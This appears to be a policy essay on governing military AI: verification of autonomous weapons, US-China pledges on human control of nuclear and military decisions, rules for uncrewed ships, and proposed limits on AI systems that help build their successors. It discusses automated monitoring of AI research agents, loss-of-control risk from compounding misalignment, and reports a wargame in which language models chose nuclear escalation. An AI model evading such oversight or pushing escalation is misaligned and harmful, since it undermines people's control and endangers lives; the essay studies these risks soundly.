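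The need for speed justifies less autonomy than planners sometimes claim. The ICRC would still allow autonomous attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, so navies could keep Phalanx. The argument for letting drones attack autonomously when their control links are jammed is stronger, but it applies best to attacks on vehicles and radars, which the ICRC's rule would also allow. Speed also leaves less time to correct mistakes. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system misclassified the aircraft as missiles. A similar mistake between two nuclear powers could start a war.

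### The same drone with different software

Suppose a small drone carries a camera, a computer and an explosive charge. Its software marks vehicles on a screen, and the drone attacks only when an operator touches one of them. A technician could remove this approval step with an overnight software update. The drone would then choose its own targets, but it would look and weigh the same as before.

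Cold War inspectors could count missile silos, which nobody could build overnight, but a drone's software could be changed the day after an inspector read it. Few armies would let an inspector read it anyway. In September, Türkiye put on record that the experts' text does not require anyone to share source code or training data. Secrecy has military as well as commercial value, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognised tanks could disguise its own tanks or lead the drone to attack something else.

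The new definition makes the problem harder in one respect, because "capable of" attacking by itself can be read in two ways. If it includes any drone that could do so after a software update, then nearly every modern armed drone is an autonomous weapon, and the category is too large to ban. If only the installed software counts, an update can move a drone into or out of the category overnight. The experts will probably have to choose between these readings by 2028.

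An attack also leaves little evidence of who or what chose the target. Even if the defenders were jamming every radio frequency at the time, a successful strike would not prove that the drone was acting alone. The pilot could have selected the target before losing contact, or steered the drone through an optical fibre that unrolled behind it, as drone crews in Ukraine do. The attacker can nearly always claim that a person made the decision.

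### Limits that someone could check

Design limits are the easiest to inspect. A switch could keep a drone's explosive charge unarmed until the drone receives a coded signal from its operator, much like the locks on nuclear weapons. Inspectors could take apart a few drones at random to check for the switch. But the owner could leave it out of other drones, and an enemy could jam the signal to keep any drone that has the switch from arming, so armies that expect jamming are unlikely to accept it. A timer that disables the drone after an hour is more acceptable because it works without a radio link. It would limit how far a mistake could spread, though it would not prevent one.

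One advantage of limits on targets and areas is that outsiders can see some of the results. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, because the status of other objects can change. A civilian bus may carry troops in the morning and civilians again by the afternoon. A destroyed bus, or the wreck of a drone far outside its permitted area, would be evidence that something had gone wrong. The experts dropped the target limit from their text before September, and the ICRC failed to get it restored.

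Even so, these limits would apply only to autonomous weapons. A piloted drone may lawfully attack a bus full of soldiers, so an army accused of breaking the rule could say that a pilot had chosen the bus. Investigators would need a record of the decision, which they might get as follows:

1. Before the mission, the army records the drone's software version, permitted targets, area and time limit. It gives a neutral body a hash of the record, the kind of short code that inspectors could use to check AI training.
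2. The drone and its control station record what the sensors saw, which target the software selected and every command from the operator.
3. The army deposits a hash of these logs soon after the mission.
4. If someone alleges a violation, the army shows the logs to investigators, who compare them with the hashes, the wreckage and the damage.

The hashes would stop an army from rewriting its logs after a scandal, but not from writing false ones in the first place. The drone's recorder would often blow up with it, and a jammed drone could not send its last data home. An army at war would also be very reluctant to show an enemy what its sensors can see. Logs would therefore work better for investigating a country's own mistakes, or reassuring a rival after a peacetime accident, than for catching a determined cheat.

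The December 2025 draft asked states to maintain internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. This requirement is modest, but investigators need records, and the experts later deleted the reference to traceability that would have supported their work. Restoring traceability and the review of modified weapons would be a sensible priority for 2027, since both directly address overnight software updates. The voluntary exchanges that Washington proposed could begin with how each military approves software changes, which officials could describe without sharing code.

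### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995, members of the same convention agreed on a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had widely adopted them. A Chinese company had been advertising such a laser in portable form, and the US Army was developing laser weapons that could damage eyes. The protocol took effect in 1998, and the United States, China and Russia have all joined it. It does not provide for inspections, but armies have not made blinding lasers a standard weapon.

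Blinding lasers were easier to give up than autonomous weapons. They did little that a rifle couldn't do, and permanent blindness horrified soldiers as well as the public. The ban was also narrow, covering only lasers "specifically designed" to blind, so armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can injure eyes. The experts on autonomous weapons instead based their definition on what a weapon can do. That closes a loophole for weapons with an innocent official purpose, but it also covers many weapons that armies already rely on, which makes a complete ban unrealistic.

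A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would resemble the laser protocol more closely. It would be narrow, draw on a similar moral revulsion, and let armies keep their defences against missiles. But armies would have a stronger incentive to cheat, because secretly letting drones hunt infantry through jamming might win battles, while secretly keeping a few blinding lasers would gain them almost nothing.

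If the consensus rule blocks a treaty again in 2028, supporters could negotiate one through the General Assembly or among themselves. Campaigners did this with anti-personnel mines, which most countries banned in 1997 after the CCW had only restricted them. Some supporters of binding rules, including South Africa, want to stay in the CCW because the major military powers take part in it. By contrast, the United States, China and Russia never joined the mine treaty.

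## Human control of nuclear launch and major military action

Negotiators have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, but two presidents can make a promise in a single meeting. Biden and Xi promised human control of nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024. Two years later in Shenzhen, according to an American official, Trump and Xi made a broader promise that covered military action in general.

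### The Lima statement

In Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The sentence follows a passage on AI risks but does not mention AI. The leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before.

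The US and Chinese governments both put the points about nuclear weapons and military AI in writing, and their wording on nuclear weapons was nearly the same. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention military AI, but the ministry's spokesperson included it about three and a half hours later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

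The United States had already promised more than the Lima wording requires. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon pledged to keep a "human in the loop" for every step essential to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons (quoted in Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). The pledge covers both the warnings that reach the president and the delivery of the president's order. Under the Lima wording, a government could automate both and still claim that a person had made the decision.

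Britain promised in 2022 that people would keep political control of its nuclear weapons, regardless of how it used AI. That year, Britain, France and the United States also presented a joint commitment, much like the American one, to the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to make a similar commitment. Xi's statement in Lima partly met that request, but Russia made no comparable pledge at the time.

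Russian doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. However, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Most accounts that Horowitz cites roughly agree that Perimeter notified the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack and, if no response came, passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order. Experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

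A system like this makes some sense for a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. If the government is sure its forces will retaliate anyway, it has less reason to launch at the first doubtful warning. Horowitz therefore expects automation to appeal to the countries least confident that their weapons would survive a first strike, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. The United States is more confident, so it gives up little by promising human control.

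Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, that most states would promise human control only if they already planned to keep people in charge. A government therefore loses little if its rival cheats on the promise. This means the Lima statement can work without inspectors, but also that it probably changed few of either government's plans.

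The report also considers a ban on uncrewed bombers and submarines that carry nuclear weapons, which no state was known to deploy in 2021. This would be easier to check, since it is clear whether a bomber has a cockpit. But the ban would cover only craft that can return to base. Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone that Vladimir Putin described in 2018, is more like a torpedo, so Russia could argue that the ban did not apply to it. Trump, Xi and Putin met as a group for the first time in November 2026, but WGCU reports that they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

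### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Bessent described the new understanding to CNBC on 20 November 2026 in three different ways, as quoted by AsiaOne. He first said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

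Read literally, these promises differ in scope. The first covers a drone's choice of a single target, the second covers only major actions, and the third covers only the moment when a major operation begins. Bessent is the treasury secretary and was speaking on television, so he may not have chosen each word carefully, but his is the only detailed account.

In the Chinese account, reported by Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That phrase could apply to any AI system, military or civilian. It is compatible with what Bessent described but does not confirm it, and officers in both countries still have no written text to follow. After Lima, by contrast, anyone could compare the two governments' statements within a day. Perhaps Xi agreed to a general principle and Bessent made it sound more specific, or perhaps Beijing wants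 to settle the details before it publishes anything.

Trump said the reason for "joint guardrails" was that super intelligence "may be too super", but he did not say whether they would include human control of military action. According to the technology site TechRadar, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous systems. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would supply drones and robots to all the armed services. It would be led by a four-star officer and sit alongside the 11 existing combatant commands, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The Pentagon needs legislation from Congress and hopes to establish the command by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous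 Warfare Command* (2026). Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will try out faster ways for soldiers and engineers to develop such weapons together.

The plan does not contradict what Bessent described. The command would help the armed services buy and use drones, which doesn't determine who approves an attack. But Hegseth justified it by citing the speed of modern war, which is also the usual reason for giving people less time to approve attacks.

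### Three cases the pledge leaves open

The table applies Bessent's three versions to three situations that officers could easily face.

| Situation | People involved in any military decision AI makes | AI not autonomous in major actions | A person launches every major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An admiral approves a three-day bombing campaign, and software picks the targets | Broken, unless approving the campaign counts as approving each target | Probably broken | Kept |
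| An officer has ten seconds to confirm each target | Kept | Kept | Kept, if somebody also approved the operation |
| A ship's air defence fires by itself | Broken, unless switching it on counts | Kept, unless the shot is a major action | Kept |

Even if the admiral studied the campaign for days before approving it, by the third day of fighting the software may be choosing targets that nobody discussed, such as a command centre that controls both ordinary and nuclear missiles. The enemy could take an attack on it for the start of a nuclear war. Horowitz and Scharre describe another danger, that leaders might agree to a ceasefire while jamming prevents the drones from receiving the order to stop. A useful rule would set a time when the admiral's approval expired and the drones stopped by themselves. It would also require human approval before the software attacked a new kind of target.

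The officer who has ten seconds to approve each target satisfies every version of the pledge, though she may have less control than the admiral. At that rate she could approve 360 targets an hour, with time to glance at a picture of each but not to find out who was in the building that morning. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warns in VOA that commanders may come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions people must make.

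The officer's superiors could test whether she is paying attention by adding a few false targets to a training exercise, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of harmless bags. If she approved the false targets, they would know she needed more time or better information. Counting how often she rejects a target would not show whether she is paying attention, because good software would give her little to reject.

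With automatic air defence, a person makes the important decision earlier, by switching on the automatic mode. Shooting down a missile is hardly a major military action, but shooting down a crewed Chinese or American aircraft might be, and the system could mistake one for the other. Nobody can reliably classify actions as major or minor beforehand if the difference depends on what the weapon hits. Instead, the Chinese and American navies could agree on when to use automatic mode. For instance, they might keep it off in peacetime whenever the other side's crewed aircraft are nearby, except during an attack.

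### Warning and advice before the order

A president who personally orders a nuclear launch may still be acting on a machine's mistake. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed American missiles approaching. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. An officer in Petrov's job today might find a more sophisticated system harder to disbelieve.

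AI could recognise the signs of a missile launch faster than people can. But there are hardly any real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train it on simulated ones, as Horowitz notes. The simulations might leave out the odd reflection or faulty sensor that causes a false alarm. An enemy or a third party might also feed the system false data. And if the system worked well for years, a government might cut the number of watch officers, or the officers might stop questioning it.

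Psychologists call this tendency to trust machines too much automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. The people with the aid did worse, because they missed problems the computer had not pointed out and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants were students, so trained officers might do better, although they would also be under far more stress.

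Familiarity with AI seems to help people judge when to trust it, but knowing a little may be worse than knowing nothing. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after receiving advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to trust it too much. The experiment tested ordinary people at a screen rather than military staff in a crisis, but it is a good reason to train the president's advisers as well as the radar operators.

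In a newer wargame study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the 21 games. No government is known to let a language model make such decisions, and a model may play a game less seriously than a person would. But if an officer asked a similar model for advice, the options it listed might lean towards escalation, and the president, though free to choose among them, would have a poor set of options.

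AI could also help here, because tired people make mistakes too and a faster system could give leaders several more minutes to check whether a warning is real. Horowitz points out that armed forces want their systems to work and dislike losing control of them, so they may be more careful than critics expect. He also worries that officers may distrust a good system and ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm. He admits that he has little evidence for either outcome, because armed forces have only begun to use modern AI in nuclear systems.

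AI could also add to the pressure on a president even if it is kept out of the warning system. If drones and sensors could follow a rival's mobile missiles and submarines, that rival might fear losing them and feel pressure to fire first. Horowitz doubts that this will happen soon. A mobile missile can move after a drone finds it and before a bomb arrives, and tracking submarines across an ocean would take an enormous number of sensors and better batteries.

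Washington and Beijing could extend the Lima statement to cover warning as well as the final decision. Horowitz mentions an agreement on human involvement in early-warning systems as one possibility. Each country might promise not to report an AI alert to its leader as a confirmed attack until trained officers had checked the original data from a second kind of sensor. Neither country could easily verify the other's promise, but each would have its own strong reason to keep it.

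### Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

The first dangerous mistake may come from an autonomous patrol boat rather than a nuclear command centre. Horowitz and Scharre note that a captain understands an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while a program follows its developers' rules even when they make no sense in the situation. They therefore suggest an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies.

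Since 2014, the United States and China have had rules for encounters at sea and in the air, but the rules' definitions seem to exclude uncrewed craft. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports this from a workshop that the charity helped fund. Extending the definitions to cover uncrewed craft would be the simplest first step.

**Marking.** An uncrewed craft could identify itself with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal. Horowitz and Scharre want the marking to show how autonomous the craft is, but its autonomy may change during a mission, for instance if it loses contact with its operator. The owner might also lie about it. The workshop's organisers instead treated remotely piloted and autonomous craft as one category, because nobody can tell them apart from a distance. A marking that showed only whether people were on board would be simpler and still useful.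 When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike partly because the drone had no crew. But a rival may be more willing to attack a craft if it knows that nobody will die.

Ships already follow international rules to prevent collisions. When two motor vessels cross, for example, the one with the other on its right must give way. Workshop participants asked whether it would be enough for autonomous vessels to obey these rules. This would prevent many accidents, but a rival that knew an uncrewed boat would always give way could keep approaching from its right and force it to go wherever the rival wanted. The agreement would therefore also need a rule against harassment, as the 1972 agreement did.

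A government could announce that its armed drones will never fire first but will return fire, which Horowitz and Scharre call a "shoot-second posture". If every country adopted this posture and every drone worked, no drone would start a fight. But a drone might mistake a flare for a shot and fire back. The other drone would then return fire under its own rule, and both governments would believe that their drone had fired second.

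Uncrewed craft have less need to defend themselves, since a navy that loses one loses only equipment. In peacetime, it would be safer for them to retreat and report an attack than to shoot back. Navies would object that rivals could then capture their drones at will. China seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines in 2016, but returned it within days, and nobody fired a shot.

Horowitz and Scharre also propose that governments give notice when they send autonomous craft into disputed areas, and that they keep such craft out of some areas altogether. Keeping them out is harder, because a government that withdrew its drones from waters it claims might appear to be weakening its claim.

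Rules about behaviour have a large advantage over limits on software, because a rival can see whether a boat gave way or fired, but not its code. A country could also announce its own rules without waiting for an agreement, much as a driver who keeps to the right helps everyone avoid a crash. But the rules will fail if obeying them puts a country at too great a disadvantage. Before the First World War, the laws of naval warfare required an attacker to stop a merchant ship and look after its crew. A submarine that surfaced to do this could easily be sunk, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

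American and Chinese ships and aircraft have continued to have dangerous encounters despite agreements in 1998 and 2014. But the two militaries have met under the 1998 agreement to discuss safety at sea, and those meetings have resumed after a break, a step welcomed in the Lima readout. In 2020, Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, proposed that the two countries adopt confidence-building measures for military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example. The maritime safety meetings would be a good place to discuss uncrewed craft, and the officers could start with the 2014 definitions.

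## Limits on AI systems that improve themselves

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. Some scientists, politicians and company heads want to limit this, because each model could help build a better one before people have understood the last. Rivals would find such limits harder to check than rules on how uncrewed ships behave, because the research happens inside a company's own computers.

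### The loop, and who does the work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a more detailed breakdown from Epoch AI: researchers decide what to work on, design an experiment, write the code, run it, analyse the results and communicate them. Ideas that work go into the next large training run. The new model then helps with the next round of research, which takes less time if the model is better at research than the old one.

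In full recursive self-improvement, AI would do all of this and build its successor with nobody directing it. That has not happened yet, but AI already does much of the work in the middle of the loop.

| Step | What AI did in 2026 | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Very little, as high-level planning was a minimal part of OpenAI's agent output | Set the priorities |
| Design | Designed every experiment in one Anthropic safety project | Chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules |
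| Build | Wrote over 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May | Directed and reviewed the code, with an AI reviewer's help |
| Run | Monitored training runs and fixed crashes | Decided whether to scale up or stop |
| Analyse | Often suggested a better next step when a researcher had gone off course | Judged which results to trust |

The safety project tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But Anthropic admits that the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

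The finding about next steps also needs care, because Anthropic tested 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn. A separate Claude, which knew how each session had ended, compared the researcher's choice with a model's, and judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. So Claude is useful for catching mistakes, but it doesn't yet choose research directions as well as a good scientist.

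Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, until people lose control. It also thinks well-aligned models might solve alignment problems that people have not. Nobody knows which is more likely, and this uncertainty is a good reason to want more time between models.

### Figures from inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. By August, Claude had reached AL4, "leads", in 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. At that level AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area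 Anthropic measured.

The 26 percent figure measures a share of the work, not an increase in research speed or the share of decisions Claude makes. Anthropic calculated it from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

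That same month, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the system was not ready to run research unsupervised.

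Other figures probably exaggerate the effect on research. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was lower. Writing more code also creates delays at other stages, such as human code review, which has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

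The companies sometimes have even less evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

No independent organisation regularly publishes figures that could be compared with these. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures use different units, and neither covers a Chinese developer. A treaty based on these figures would rely on measurements made by the companies it regulates.

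Outside evaluators could build an independent series of results by running a test like one of Anthropic's on American and Chinese models. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The test would measure only one research skill, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up in real training.

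### What the proposals would forbid

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. They said in a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The proposed limit covers a system that builds new systems of similar or greater ability as well as one that alters itself. It would allow any amount of automated research if a person approved it and took some part.

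The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It left the choice of red lines to the governments, but its organisers offered examples, including a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This is stricter than a rule about conduct, because a company could break it by building a system with that ability, even if the system never used it. With only weeks left before the deadline, the United States and China have not agreed on any such limit.

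The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI, counted about 1,337 signatures from employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The letter forbids nothing because, as the Center for American Progress points out, it does not define the mechanism for pacing.

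Amodei took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He proposed embedding evaluators in each company, then setting common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as this could be verified. Companies would keep training models but leave enough time to make them safe.

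His next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), added "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. Safety and alignment work would be exempt. Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial with a 14-day wait and has postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January.

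The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is again the strictest proposal. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. It would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, including research done entirely by people. The treaty is meant to stop companies from reaching more powerful models, while the other proposals mainly limit how fast they do so.

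### Human sign-off

Under a sign-off rule like the Beijing one, an inspector could ask who has the authority to start a large training run, look at the approval records, and check whether the data centre's software blocks a run without that person's key. She could also ask the people who signed what they thought they were approving. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to do this, since they could see whether anyone had read the proposal before signing.

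People can't approve everything that agents do, however. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, Mint reports. At ten seconds each, checking a billion decisions would occupy about 16,500 full-time workers for a month. Anthropic uses automated monitoring instead. Its online monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, and a second system referred about 50 cases a week to people.

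So the rule would have to cover a few large decisions, such as starting a training run or putting a new model to work on research. It would have the same weakness as the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, because a manager might approve a run that agents had designed, coded and tested while knowing little more than its name and budget. Inspectors could make such approvals harder by asking her to explain in writing what had changed since the last model and what evidence she had that the change was safe. If agents had written the explanation too, interviewing her would probably reveal it.

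### A measured rate of progress

Amodei's proposed waiting period would limit how many times a year AI models can help build their successors. If each model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be only about four generations a year, even if training took no time. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Anthropic's 14-day trial allows 26. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. His proposal would also allow a qualified agency to extend the wait.

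An inspector would need the date training ended and a record of which model the agents used for each project. Companies can produce both, but a developer that updates its model every week could claim it never finishes a new one. The safety exemption is another gap, because some alignment methods also make models more useful, as RLHF did. A company could have its new model write practice problems "for safety" and then train an older model on them.

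The wait also does not limit how much better each model may be. A rule could instead limit measured progress, such as growth in the length of software tasks that models can complete. According to Anthropic, that length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. It therefore grows eightfold in a year, rather than about 3.3 times at the slower rate. Governments could agree to return to the slower rate.

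Inspectors could then use model evaluations, without knowing who wrote the code. But the best models are nearing the limit of what the tests can measure. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest it could measure. Test scores also rise when a company buys more chips or a human researcher has a good idea, so this rule would slow AI progress whatever its source. And a company could hide its best model until the model had already done the damage or trained the next one.

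### A cap on compute for automated research

AI agents need computing power both to operate and to run their experiments, so governments could limit how much of it a company uses for automated research. Such a limit would matter most if people were no longer involved in the research. Anthropic expects that the pace of progress would then depend largely on the supply of computing power.

Companies already keep some of the records inspectors would need. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at the company's prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Anthropic calculates what share of its AI-driven research compute goes to safety work (about 12 percent in one week of July). An inspector could read the record of which jobs ran on which chips and compare the total with monitoring data from the data centre.

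An inspector would have trouble checking what each computing job was for. An agent that speeds up a training program and an agent that speeds up a customer's payroll program do much the same work on the same chips. If only the first counted towards a cap on self-improvement, a company would be tempted to describe its research as work for customers.

A cap on a single model would also be easy to get around. In August OpenAI restricted research with GPT-6 Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2 percent, but increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of that drop, so the total hardly changed. The researchers had simply found other legitimate uses for expensive chips. A cap would therefore have to cover all of a company's automated research, whichever model is used.

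### One crash, three rules

A routine upgrade at Anthropic once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that a debugging option was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would have needed two or three days.

The sign-off rule would allow this repair, because a human engineer asked for it. But she did not know what Claude would find, and if she had set up an agent to investigate every crash automatically, it would be hard to say whether she had approved each repair. Under a speed limit, the repair might bring the next model forward by a day or two, which no evaluation could detect. Using a new model for the repair during that model's waiting period would break Amodei's rule only if fixing a crash counts as improving later models.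 Two hours of one agent's time would barely count toward the compute cap, but thousands of such repairs could make a large difference to a year's research.

AI-written code is a problem for all three rules because so much of it indirectly helps to build AI. Rules that covered every useful repair would prohibit ordinary software maintenance, but exempting maintenance would let AI agents do much of the work that speeds up research. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft do not depend on who wrote the code, but they could also apply to a graduate student who finds a more efficient way to train models.

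A workable limit would probably exempt ordinary code and apply to events that happen only a few times a year. Governments could require approval before a large training run and a waiting period before developers use a new model in their research. They could delay the compute cap until AI agents begin to choose research directions themselves. These rules would still allow research to accelerate considerably, but inspectors could check dates and records instead of judging the purpose of each line of code.

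### What a violation would gain

Suppose one country runs undeclared automated research at *s* times the normal pace for *m* months, while its rival keeps to the normal pace. The violator makes *sm* months of progress and the rival makes *m*, so the violator gains

*sm* − *m* = (*s* − 1)*m* months.

If the secret project runs at three times the normal pace for four months, it gains eight months on its rival. If the rival finds out after two months and the project stops at once, it gains four. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An eight-month gain could therefore erase the American lead if the project were Chinese, or roughly double it if the project were American.

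The table gives the gain, in months of normal progress, for three speeds.

| Pace of the secret research | Stopped after 1 month | Stopped after 2 months | Stopped after 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times normal | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 times normal | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 times normal | 9 | 18 | 36 |

The first row is a rough estimate of what Anthropic's 26 percent could mean. If that share of the work took no time and the other 74 percent went at its ordinary speed, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the overall speedup. The estimate could be too low, because Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead. To make research three times as fast, AI would have to take over at least two-thirds of the work and do it almost instantly, or take over more and do it somewhat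 more slowly.

Assuming a constant pace is also too simple if the research improves the AI systems doing it. Suppose the secret project starts at twice the normal pace and speeds up steadily to four times over four months. It still gains 8 months, but only 3 of them in the first half. Detecting the project after two months would then prevent 5 of the 8 months of gain.

Even after discovery, the violator keeps gaining until the research stops. If the two governments argue for another month while it continues, the gain in the basic example rises from four months to six. The violator also keeps whatever it has learned. To hold the gain to two months, governments would have to find and stop the project within a month if research runs at three times the normal pace, and within about a week if it runs at ten times. Occasional inspections would not be enough at the faster pace, so evaluators would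 have to be in the building all the time.

A stricter agreement makes cheating more rewarding. If the honest side has agreed to work at half the normal pace, a rival that secretly works at triple the normal pace for four months gains the equivalent of 10 months of normal progress over it. If the honest side has stopped, the gain is 12 months. A full pause therefore needs better verification than a slowdown does. Anthropic wants developers to be able to slow or pause together, but it says a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. It also says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

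### The objections

On 8 September Bessent gave the usual American objection: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a strong argument against stopping alone, especially as a secret Chinese project would gain most while American companies stood still. Amodei partly agrees. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But Bessent's argument doesn't rule out a slower pace. If the rules made American research 20 percent slower and China continued as before, a nine-month lead would last 45 months. If they halved its speed, the lead would last 18 months. American companies could therefore be somewhat more cautious for a limited time without losing their lead, and Washington could use that time to find out whether China really would refuse to pause.

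Beijing objects that the proposal would keep China behind. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese side dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". He attributes the phrase to Xi himself, though a reply to a company head would more usually come from the foreign ministry. The state newspaper Global Times wrote that the aim was to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". There are some grounds for the objection, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and make sure that no slowdown lets it overtake the United States, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes.

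The limits would apply first to American companies, which are closest to self-improving AI. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably fears a reckless American laboratory more than one of its own, and that nationwide chaos caused by a rogue AI would threaten the Communist Party's rule. This gives Beijing a reason to want limits on American companies, but much less reason to accept limits of its own while the chip controls stay in place.

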